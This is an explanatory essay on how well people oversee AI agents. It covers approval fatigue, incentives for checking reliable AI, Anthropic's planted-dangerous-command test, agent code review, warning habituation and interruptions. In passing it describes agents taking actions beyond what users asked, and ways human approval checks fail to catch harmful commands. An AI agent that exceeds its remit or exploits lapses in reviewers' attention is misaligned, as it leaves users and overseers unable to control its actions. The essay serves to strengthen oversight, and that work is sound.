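Attempts to motivate people had mixed results. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people find rare letters but not cancers. Reading about the medical importance of the task reduced missed cancers without a measurable rise in false alarms. However, each group had only 20 people, and the motivated group was more willing to report a cancer (a lower "criterion"), which should normally lead to more false alarms.

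Rewards act more directly on the costs in the formula. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people searched for three targets that appeared at different rates, and they earned points that counted as entries in a £25 lottery. When rare targets were worth more points, people found them faster and missed fewer than when all targets were worth the same. But at these small stakes, rarity still affected performance more than reward did. The paper also describes earlier experiments by Navalpakkam and colleagues, in which people combined rarity and value almost ideally, and two other studies with contradictory results.

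A larger reward for catches should also raise false alarms, unless it makes people search more carefully. In the table above, counting a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 10 times, raises the catch rate from 44% to 84% and the false alarm rate from 1.6% to 16%. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) similarly found that bonuses meant to stop people relying too much on AI advice could also make them rely on it less when the AI was better than they were.

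### Paying people to check a reliable AI

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that as AI becomes more reliable, employers have to pay more to keep people checking it. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an employer might respond by delaying the use of better AI, accepting its occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

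*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) presents a general version of the model. An AI produces a wrong output with probability p. A worker chooses how hard to check the output, and more effort makes them more likely to correct an error. The employer can't see the worker's effort and pays according to the accuracy of the final output. The worker knows how often the AI is wrong and cares only about pay and effort.

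Suppose the employer pays a bonus for every correct output. Checking earns the worker extra money only when the AI is wrong, so halving the AI's error rate halves the reward for checking. To keep effort constant, the employer must double the bonus.

In the paper's simplest example, a worker who puts in effort e corrects a share e of errors, at a personal cost of e²/2. The bonus needed to get that effort is e/p, where p is the AI's error rate. For the worker to correct 80% of errors, the bonus must be 8 units when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 80 units at 1% and 800 units at 0.1%. The effort costs the worker only 0.32 units in each case. Most of the bonus pays for outputs that the AI got right without the worker's help. Yin and colleagues prove that more complicated payments based on accuracy can slow this growth but can't stop it.

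The paradox depends largely on the assumption that pay can't fall below zero. If the employer could fine the worker for each uncorrected error, the fine at an error rate of 1% would also have to be 80 units, but it would apply to only 0.2% of outputs, for an average of 0.16 units per output. Employers can rarely fine people on that scale, but the prospect of losing a job or a good reputation may work similarly. Real reviewers may also care about doing the job well, so the paradox is probably weaker in practice than in the model.

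People seem to check less when an AI looks reliable. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put less effort into checking facts when they saw confident AI predictions.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying workers a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, a bonus of 16 units for each correction produces the same 80% effort. The bonuses cost an average of 0.64 units per output, however rarely the AI itself makes a mistake. They tested this with simulated workers who behaved according to the model's assumptions, so the results don't show how real people would respond.

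The model also assumes that workers never change a correct output, so it leaves out false alarms. In the data-labelling work that Yin and colleagues consider, a worker has to supply the right answer to earn the bonus. A reviewer of agents only has to click "refuse", and could earn every bonus by refusing everything. Any bonus for catching planted cases would therefore need a penalty for needless refusals, which brings back the trade-off in the formula.

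Choosing a less reliable agent to keep reviewers alert could easily let more dangerous actions through. If 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous and reviewers catch 84% of them, about 1.6 dangerous actions per 1,000 get through. If only 0.1% are dangerous, one per 1,000 gets through even with no review. This comparison assumes that both agents' dangerous actions do equal harm. An agent that fails less often but does much more harm each time could still be the worse choice.

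## How repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny

People who approve an AI agent's actions one after another often stop reading them closely. When Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a plainly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it about 5% of the time. This is partly because dangerous actions are rare. Repetition probably makes it worse, although the best evidence for that comes from computer security warnings rather than agents.

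### Three reasons for a rising approval rate

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. The reviewer starts approving familiar requests before reading them. Complacency is a response to the agent rather than the request. After many successes, the reviewer checks the agent's work less than its actual error rate warrants. In justified trust, the reviewer relies on the agent more because it makes fewer mistakes.

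All three raise the approval rate. Suppose 50 of an agent's first 1,000 actions are bad, and the reviewer stops 35 of them along with 28 good ones, so the approval rate is 94%. Some months later the rate is 96%. If the agent now takes only 15 bad actions per 1,000 and the reviewer is as careful as before, four or five bad actions get through. If the agent hasn't improved and the reviewer catches only 20 of the 50, 30 get through.

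A team could tell these cases apart by counting the agent's bad actions independently and planting the same test actions early and late. A lower catch rate still wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong, because a reviewer has good reason to object less when the agent is safer. For a reviewer with d′ = 2 who treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best catch rate falls from 44% to 10% when the share of dangerous actions falls from 1% to 0.1%. The number of dangerous actions that get through also falls, from 5.6 to 0.9 per 1,000 actions.

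To separate habituation from complacency, the team has to change something and see how reviewers react:

| Change | Habituation | Complacency | Justified trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same request gets a new look | Catch rate recovers | Little change | Little change |
| Reviewers have a few days without requests | Catch rate partly recovers | Little change | Little change |
| An unfamiliar agent sends requests that look the same | Little change | Reviewers check more | Reviewers check more |
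| The agent starts making more mistakes | Little change | Reviewers react too late | Reviewers soon check more |

The classic evidence on complacency comes from *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which people flew a flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied, but they caught the failures well when watching the gauges was their only job. Developers usually answer approval requests in the middle of other work, so their situation is closer to flying and watching the gauges at the same time.

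### Anthropic's test with a planted command

Anthropic recruited the testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. They refused 143 of the 1,053 planted commands, one per session, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures imply this breakdown:

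| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to catch too.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, so the test environment matters more than chance. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and the vendor was paying them to get through coding work. Approving a risky command in a disposable environment isn't obviously careless. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 82% of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.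 Developers working on their own production systems may therefore refuse more than 13.6% of such commands. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and regular users may have clicked through thousands of requests before a dangerous one appears.

It's also unclear how much the testers knew about the commands. The article calls them professional testers, but the caption of an Anthropic chart in the article calls them "paid developers".

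People who expect danger do far better. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to erase the whole disk. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of errands in which 7 of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided on each action individually stopped 60% of those seven and wrongly refused about 6% of the actions the task required.

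Neither study is directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the people and the dangers differed. But if the planted commands were as obvious as Anthropic describes, inability to recognise them can't be the main reason 86% of testers approved them.

Planting only one command per session was sensible because testers would already have been suspicious by the second. But this means each tester provides only one answer, so the study can't show that any individual became less careful. The fall from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests compares different testers.

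The testers who got the dangerous command early may have differed from the start from those who got it late, because a tester who reads every command slowly may never reach the 50th request. Suppose careful testers refuse 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones refuse 5%, however many requests they have already reviewed. If 60% of the testers who get the command early are careful, the early catch rate is 17%. If only hasty testers reach 50 requests, the late rate is 5%. The catch rate would then fall exactly as Anthropic reported without any tester becoming less careful.

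Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose the moment for the planted command or how many testers saw it late. The classifier's block rate stayed flat, which suggests the late commands weren't harder to recognise. Some real loss of attention seems likely, but its size is unknown. A better test would give every tester the same number of requests and put the dangerous one at a random position.

Wauters avoided part of this problem because he grouped plays by how many commands the player had completed. In every group, players missed fewer threats after the first few commands, then more towards the end. They were also running out of time by then, and Wauters acknowledges that they may have rushed to fit in a few more answers.

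### Standing permissions

Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier article on auto mode, so the share they refuse has more than halved, from 7% to 3%. This could be because users have become more habituated or because the agent has improved.

Many users have turned off some or all of the requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allow any shell command. Many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again"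 for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with checks turned off.

Standing rules remove many routine requests, and the most permissive users stop using manual approval entirely. The remaining requests should therefore be riskier and the remaining users pickier, yet these users still approve 97% of requests.

Experienced users give the agent more freedom. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found in a study of usage that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Anthropic sees growing trust as one likely reason. The difference may also arise because people who dislike the agent's mistakes probably stop using it long before their 750th session, which leaves the more trusting users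 in the data.

Practitioners' own accounts suggest a mixture of motives. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may well be higher. But 77% also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so for unexpected requests. These respondents are rationing their attention, which works as long as dangerous requests look unusual.

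In Wauters's game, the harmful command that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 65% of them approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and in the game the script sent data to an outside server. The agent's log showed the script just above the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files.

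Asking less often might seem the obvious way to restore attention, but in Yan's experiment it didn't. One group of 35 people first set their own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then received 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for people who approved everything individually, and were more permissive:

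| | Approved every action | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved, of those shown | 40% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions carried out, of all seven | 40% | 60% |

Selection explains part of the gap in the second row, because people who chose "never" for private data didn't see requests to read it. It can't explain the gap in the third row, which counts every action. Perhaps people felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, but Yan doesn't establish the reason. Yan also added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Eighteen requests in a few minutes may be too few for habituation to have much effect.

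### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. They probably do, but several other differences between plans and requests would produce a gap even if users read both with equal care.

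A plan contains many steps, and an objection to any one of them is enough to reject it. If users would object to 3% of individual steps, and the objections were independent, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans. People may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design. Once they have approved a plan, they already expect most of the commands that follow, so they should find less to refuse.

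Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than refusing a command, because the agent hasn't done anything yet, whereas refusing a command interrupts work in progress. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Without that distinction, a developer who dislikes the approach has no good way to say so when asked to approve the 20th command.

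*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the ways agents ask for approval and found that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information. Most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the information matters. Their example is a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, and only the file's history makes the request unsafe. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays:

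| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Between the first display and the last, people became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8) and readier to object (c fell from about 0.75 to 0.2). The improvement from the third display to the fourth could be due to chance, but the benefit of the extra facts is clearer.

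When requests include too little evidence, people can therefore approve actions they shouldn't, even among the first dozen. Claude Code's 97% approval rate may partly reflect evidence that was missing from the first request onward, rather than worn-down attention. The two problems also make each other worse, because users have little reason to keep reading prompts that never help them decide.

### Approval of agents' code over seven months

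*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same reviewers over time, which Anthropic's study couldn't do. It used public GitHub records of 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents. These people were auditing agents' work rather than answering approval requests. A reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes or just leave comments. More than half of the reviews only left comments, which is why approval rates are so much lower than in Claude Code.

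| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, first half and second half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Approved, first tenth and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested, first tenth and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines per review, first tenth and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median wait from submission to review, first half and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

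Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the rest.

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good and sensibly approved more of it. They may have had a growing backlog, which delayed their reviews and pushed them towards approval. Or they may have become habituated and inspected the code less. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, combined with a heavier workload, mainly because comments fell by 22% as approvals rose. Comments also tended to fall most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most (a correlation of −0.56).

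That argument is weaker than it looks, because comments usually point out problems, so their number depends on how many problems the code has as well as on how hard the reviewer looks. If agents had started writing better code, careful reviewers would have approved more and commented less, and both changes would have been largest among those who received the most of that code. The longer wait doesn't show which explanation is right either, because it runs from submission to review, and nobody may have been reading the code for most of that time.

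Reviewers didn't simply become more lenient about all code. In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved 31% of agents' pull requests and 38% of people's. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29%, while the rate for agents had risen to about ten percentage points above that. But the same divergence would appear if agents had improved, or if people had kept the hard problems and given agents the easy ones.

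Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time, and found that approval changed with experience rather than time. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating the two. The size of pull requests did not change, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a short change can be harder to get right than a long one.

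The paper acknowledges that the study didn't measure code quality, and all four main agents received updates during 2025. The data therefore can't show whether reviewers' trust was justified or came from habituation. New reviewers could assess the quality of a random sample of early and late pull requests without knowing the dates. If they found at least as many faults in the late requests that had passed review as in the early ones, scrutiny had probably fallen.

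### Habituation to security warnings

Software has long asked people for permission, with similar results. *User Account Control* (Fathi, 2008) describes how people responded to the prompts that Windows Vista showed before any change to the system. Home users with administrator rights approved 89% of them. An update and changes by other software makers then cut the share of sessions with a prompt from 50% to 33%, but users approved 91% of the remaining prompts. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific reasons why a prompt had appeared, compared with 83% when the prompt was redesigned.

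The strongest evidence of habituation comes from *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, because the researchers knew which requests were unsafe and followed the same people for three weeks. They set up an app store and asked students to install and rate three apps on their own phones every weekday. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Four were off limits, including charging the user's credit card and deleting photos, and the students had to pass a quiz on these four before they started. The students believed the store had no connection with the researchers, so the risk seemed real.

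The 102 students who stayed in the study saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, but the share of risky apps they refused fell from 87% to 64%. They also knew the rule, so neither overload nor ignorance explains the fall very well.

About half the students saw a warning whose colours, symbols and animations changed each time. Their refusal rate for risky apps fell from 87% to 76%, while the rate for students who always saw the same design fell from 87% to 55%. Changing a warning's design doesn't make an app safer, so a difference this large suggests habituation rather than trust. A moving warning may also be harder to ignore, but that alone wouldn't explain why both groups started at the same rate and then diverged.

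Rest also helped. The odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after at least a day without warnings, though the evidence for this was much weaker than for the overall decline. In a second experiment, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day week. Attention to the warnings fell within each day and partly recovered overnight, but still declined over the week.

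Some of what the students learned was true, because nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. People who approve an agent's actions also usually see nothing bad happen.

Earlier experiments that Vance and colleagues review show that people take in little once clicking through messages becomes routine. In one, people repeatedly dismissed the same message until its content changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. Anthropic's testers faced a similar situation when a dangerous command appeared in a familiar prompt.

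Reviewers can become habituated to a dangerous request they have never seen before. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments in which people who were used to ignoring everyday notifications also paid less attention to security warnings that were new to them. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different response. When an agent's request to run a test looks just like its request to delete a database, each approval of a harmless request may weaken the reviewer's response to the dangerous one.

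### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians had overridden 53%. The researchers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged about half of them appropriate, including 92% of those for allergy alerts but only 12% of those for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are poor or that clinicians are wrongly dismissing good ones, and researchers have to check individual cases to tell which.

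*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) tested two explanations for overrides, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. If clinicians were becoming habituated, they should have responded well to a new alert at first and then less and less, but there was no such decline. Clinicians were 30% less likely to act on a reminder for each additional reminder during the same visit. They also acted on fewer reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

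The two studies measured different things, which may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the steady decline in the app store. The students saw one kind of warning that never had a consequence, while a clinician's reminder concerns a particular patient and is sometimes useful. An agent's approval requests can resemble either. Twenty requests to run the same test command are like repeated reminders about one patient, and a reviewer who ignores the last 19 misses nothing unless the test has changed.

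## Interruptions and switching between agents

In laboratory experiments, even a three-second interruption makes people more likely to lose their place in a series of steps. They may skip a step without noticing, although they do the remaining steps as accurately as before. Interrupted nurses also miss more medication errors in some kinds of checks, but a large trial found no benefit from having nurses wear "do not interrupt" vests.

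Reviewers of AI agents face two kinds of interruption. An approval request can interrupt the reviewer's own work, for example when an agent asks to install a package while a programmer is writing code. Much of the harm is then to the programmer's code, though a programmer impatient to get back to it may also decide on the request too quickly. A phone call or a colleague can also interrupt a review, and the reviewer may then miss a fault. People who run several agents can have both problems at once, because one agent's request may arrive while they are reviewing another agent's work.

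### The stages of an interruption

Suppose a reviewer is checking an agent's plan to change a customer database. They need to confirm that the agent has chosen the right database, that a backup exists, that the command affects only the intended rows and that the user asked for the change. After the second check, another agent asks for permission to send an email.

1. **Alert.** The new request appears. The reviewer may have a moment to note where they are before turning to it.
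2. **Suspension.** The reviewer leaves the database checks, intending to come back.
3. **Other task.** They read the email and decide whether the agent may send it.
4. **Resumption lag.** They return to the database and work out what to do next. The lag runs from their last response in the email task to their first step back in the database checks.
5. **Recovery.** They regain their normal speed and accuracy.

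People sometimes never reach the fourth stage because they forget to go back. An approval request offers some protection because the agent stays stopped until someone answers, but an unfinished audit may have no such reminder.

The leading explanation for these costs is the memory-for-goals model, which Altmann and Trafton proposed in 2002. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. A goal is a mental representation of an intention to do something, and each goal has a level of activation. The most active goal determines what the person does. Using a goal raises its activation, which then fades with time.

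While the reviewer reads the email, the goal of checking the database fades. When they return, they have to reactivate it, which takes time and can fail if another goal is more active. Something on the screen that reminds them of the goal can help.

In a later version of the model, people keep their place by remembering the last step they completed and using their knowledge of the sequence to choose the next one. The reviewer may check the backup again if their memory of checking it has faded, or skip counting the rows if they wrongly remember having done it.

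### Errors after three-second interruptions

In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) tested how short an interruption can be and still cause errors. They taught 300 students a task with seven steps, one for each letter of UNRAVEL. At the U step, for example, students decided whether a character was underlined or italic, and at the R step whether it was red or yellow. After L they started again at U. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next.

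About once every six steps, the students had to type a few characters into a box before continuing. Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average, and typing two took 2.8 seconds. The researchers then counted sequence errors, in which a student repeated or skipped a step:

| Average interruption | Sequence errors on the first step back | Sequence errors on later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
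| 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The longer interruptions roughly tripled sequence errors and the shorter ones doubled them. The effect disappeared by the second step after students returned to the task. When students chose the right step, they didn't give more wrong answers after an interruption, so their attention hadn't generally suffered.

People also hardly slowed down after being interrupted. Their first step after the longer interruptions took 3.04 seconds, compared with 2.73 seconds for later steps, and the shorter interruptions caused no measurable delay. Someone who has lost their place may therefore carry on without a pause that would alert them to it.

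Altmann and colleagues suggest that doing one step normally prepares people for the next, and that an interruption stops this preparation. Fading memory can't be the whole explanation, because the shorter interruptions lasted no longer than an ordinary step.

The longer interruptions caused about four extra sequence errors per 100 interruptions. At these rates, someone doing seven steps would have a 12% chance of at least one sequence error without an interruption and a 16% chance if interrupted once. Real reviewers may make fewer errors, because the experimenters told students who scored above 90% to work faster. Some sequence errors are also harmless, since repeating a check only takes extra time. After an interruption, students were at least as likely to repeat the step they had just done as to skip one.

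The distinction between the two kinds of error matters more to reviewers than the exact rates. If an approval request shows everything the reviewer needs, approving or rejecting it is close to a single judgement, and a previous interruption may do little harm. An audit usually involves several checks, and a reviewer who skips one can miss a fault they would easily have recognised. But the students could see everything they needed to answer each question, while a reviewer often has to compare a command with instructions they read earlier. An interruption could also weaken their memory of those instructions.

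A display that shows which checks are complete might prevent many of these errors. Earlier studies mostly found that interruptions caused delays rather than errors, and Altmann and colleagues suggest this was because many of the screens showed enough information for people to work out where they had left off. People using such a display might still need a few seconds to find their place, but that is a much smaller problem than missing a check.

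### Timing and frequency

In *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2025), students sorted digits in a sequence of six steps, such as deciding whether a digit was odd or even. The sequence stayed at the top of the screen except during interruptions, but nothing marked the steps already done. Sequence errors still rose from 1.5% to 7.3% after interruptions of two or four seconds. (The paper's table of error rates doesn't match these averages, so the size of the rise is less certain than its direction.) This suggests that a list of checks also needs to record which ones the reviewer has finished.

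The researchers expected interruptions to do the least harm halfway through, because students seemed to memorise the six steps as two groups of three. The results only partly supported this:

| Interruption came before | Extra time for the first step back |
|---|---|
| Second step | 0.49 seconds |
| Third step, the last in the first group | 0.64 seconds |
| Fourth step, the first in the second group | 0.52 seconds |

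Interruptions were most disruptive just before the end of a group of steps. Interruptions between groups were less disruptive, but no better than those near the start of a group. The memory-for-goals model doesn't predict this pattern, because under that model people should have more trouble the more completed steps they have to tell apart. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that people also remember finishing a whole group, which helps them find the next one.

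If so, making the groups more obvious should help. Radović and Manzey (2019, *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*) taught people an eight-step task using the made-up German acronym WORTKLAU, which joins the words for "word" and "theft". When they added a hyphen between the two halves, people coped better with interruptions at that point. Similar divisions might help in a long audit, where a person could finish all the checks on data before starting those on permissions.

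The effect of frequency is harder to summarise. Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, gave students 96 five-step tasks. In each interruption, they had to sort ten letters into vowels and consonants. The group with the fewest interruptions had 24, and the group with the most had 214:

| Interruptions | First step back | Sequence errors on the first step back | Each step in tasks without interruptions |
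|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.34 seconds | 13.7% | 1.05 seconds |
| 214 | 1.68 seconds | 4.0% | 1.46 seconds |

Frequently interrupted students resumed their task faster, and made fewer errors when resuming, than students interrupted less often. When the researchers compared only each group's first 23 interruptions, the difference in speed disappeared but the difference in errors remained, so practice explained only the faster resumption. Radović and colleagues think the frequently interrupted students had begun preparing for interruptions, perhaps by making more effort to remember each completed step.

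Because of that preparation, students who expected frequent interruptions took 39% longer on each step, even in uninterrupted tasks. Two other groups had 72 interruptions each but were no slower on uninterrupted tasks than the group with 24, so the slowdown may appear only when interruptions are very frequent.

A lower error rate per interruption also doesn't mean fewer errors overall. At the published rates, 24 interruptions would produce about three sequence errors and 214 would produce about nine. Frequent interruptions could easily make each return to the task easier but the whole job worse, which may help explain why earlier studies seem to disagree. In one study that Radović and colleagues review, which measured performance over the whole problem, people were slower and made more errors with 12 interruptions per problem than with four. In another, which measured only the return to the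 task, people resumed faster when interruptions came every 10 seconds instead of every 30.

A programmer who receives constant approval requests may therefore get quicker at returning to their own code but write it more slowly, even while no request is waiting. That is an extrapolation from students who were interrupted about every two steps. For approval requests, what matters most is how accurately people make decisions during an interruption, and this is also unclear. The researchers mainly measured the interrupted task, and Radović and colleagues recommend studying the interrupting task.

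Interruptions aren't always harmful. Short pauses helped people in the early watch-keeping experiments, who were repeating one simple judgement and didn't have to keep track of their place in a sequence of steps. A similar pause halfway through an audit might make a reviewer lose their place and skip a check.

### Interrupted nurses

Nurses who give out medicines are a useful comparison for reviewers because their work has many steps and is often interrupted. Westbrook and colleagues observed 98 nurses at two Sydney hospitals giving 4,271 doses of medicine (*Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, 2010). The nurses were interrupted during 53% of the doses.

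Among nurses, the estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four (margin of error 2.9% to 7.4%). Each interruption was associated with about 12% more procedural failures, such as poor hygiene, and about 13% more clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. Experienced nurses were no less likely to make clinical errors than less experienced ones.

The raw figures are less clear. Clinical errors occurred in 25.3% of doses without interruptions and 38.9% of doses with three, but only about 175 doses had three interruptions. The published counts imply a rate of about 24% for all other interrupted doses, which is no higher than the rate without interruptions. The estimated increase per interruption may differ from this because it adjusts for other factors or counts several errors in one dose. Procedural failures rose more steadily, from 70% of doses without interruptions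 to 78% of the other interrupted doses and 85% of doses with three interruptions.

The study also can't show that interruptions caused the errors. A complicated injection takes longer to prepare than a tablet, so it offers more opportunities for both interruptions and mistakes.

*Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* (Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. In a simulated chemotherapy unit, with actors as patients and colleagues, 18 nurses from a Toronto cancer centre did the same kinds of task with and without interruptions. The researchers had planted an error for the nurses to find in five of the tasks, so the set-up resembles a test of reviewers. Another 19 nurses later did the interrupted version with several safeguards in place.

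| Task | Nurses who failed, no interruptions (of 18) | Nurses who failed, interruptions (of 18) | Nurses who failed, interruptions and safeguards (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the wrong drug name | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Notice the wrong dose | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Notice the wrong volume in a syringe | 9 | 16 | 11 |
| Notice the wrong volume set on a pump | 10 | 17 | 11 |
| Notice the wrong patient's name | 7 | 6 | 6 |
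| Inject a drug at the right speed | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| Set up an infusion correctly | 0 | 7 | 1 |

Across the five checking tasks, the catch rate fell from 63% to 46% with interruptions. Almost all of the drop came from the two volume checks. Interruptions had no clear effect on the other three tasks, although a group of 18 is too small to rule out an effect.

The number of interruptions doesn't explain the difference, since the syringe check had one and the dose check had four. Prakash and colleagues suggest that nurses are more vigilant about names and doses. Nurses may also have skipped the volume checks after an interruption. The researchers had earlier seen interrupted nurses in the same unit leave out some of the required comparisons. Skipped checks would fit the laboratory finding that interrupted people lose their place but judge each step as well as before.

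The safeguards included a transparent booth around the computer, software that required nurses to confirm each check and showed which were complete, and a visual timer for injections. Interrupted nurses who had these safeguards caught 65% of the planted errors, about as many as uninterrupted nurses had caught without them. The actors interrupted as often as before, so the safeguards must have helped nurses cope with interruptions rather than avoid them. But the nurses who had the safeguards also had 30 minutes of training, and the researchers tested the safeguards together, so it isn't clear which ones worked. The researchers also didn't report false alarms.

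Another approach is to prevent interruptions. In 2011 the French health authority recommended that nurses wear a "do not interrupt" vest while preparing and giving medicines. Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, randomly assigned 29 hospital units to use the vests or carry on as usual. Observers found errors in 7.1% of doses in the units with vests and 6.2% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Nurses wore the vests for 90% of the doses observed, so refusal to wear them doesn't explain the result.

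Interruptions affected 15% of doses with vests and 21% without, and Berdot and colleagues concluded that the vests had no effect on interruptions either. The trial is therefore weak evidence on whether preventing interruptions would prevent errors. It shows that a sign asking people to stay away may achieve little. Unlike the Sydney study, the trial found no association between interruptions and errors.

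The hospital evidence supports helping people resume their work more than it supports asking others not to interrupt them. Software that records completed checks would be easy to add to an audit of an agent's work. Reviewers' interruptions are also easier to control than nurses', because many of them come from software that can hold a message until a check is finished.

### Leaving an agent and coming back

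People who use agents often interrupt themselves. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Eleven switched to other work while an agent was running. They found it hard to know whether to stay, because a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", as one put it.

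A user who switches to other work still has to keep the agent in mind, because it may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any time. Staying to watch wasn't much better. Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but they mostly found its record of actions hard to follow. One sometimes missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

The researchers built a side panel that pointed out decisions the agent had made and let users ask questions about the task while they waited. In a test with 16 people, users spent less time away from the task and felt their attention was less fragmented, but they reported more mental effort. The test didn't measure whether they caught more faults.

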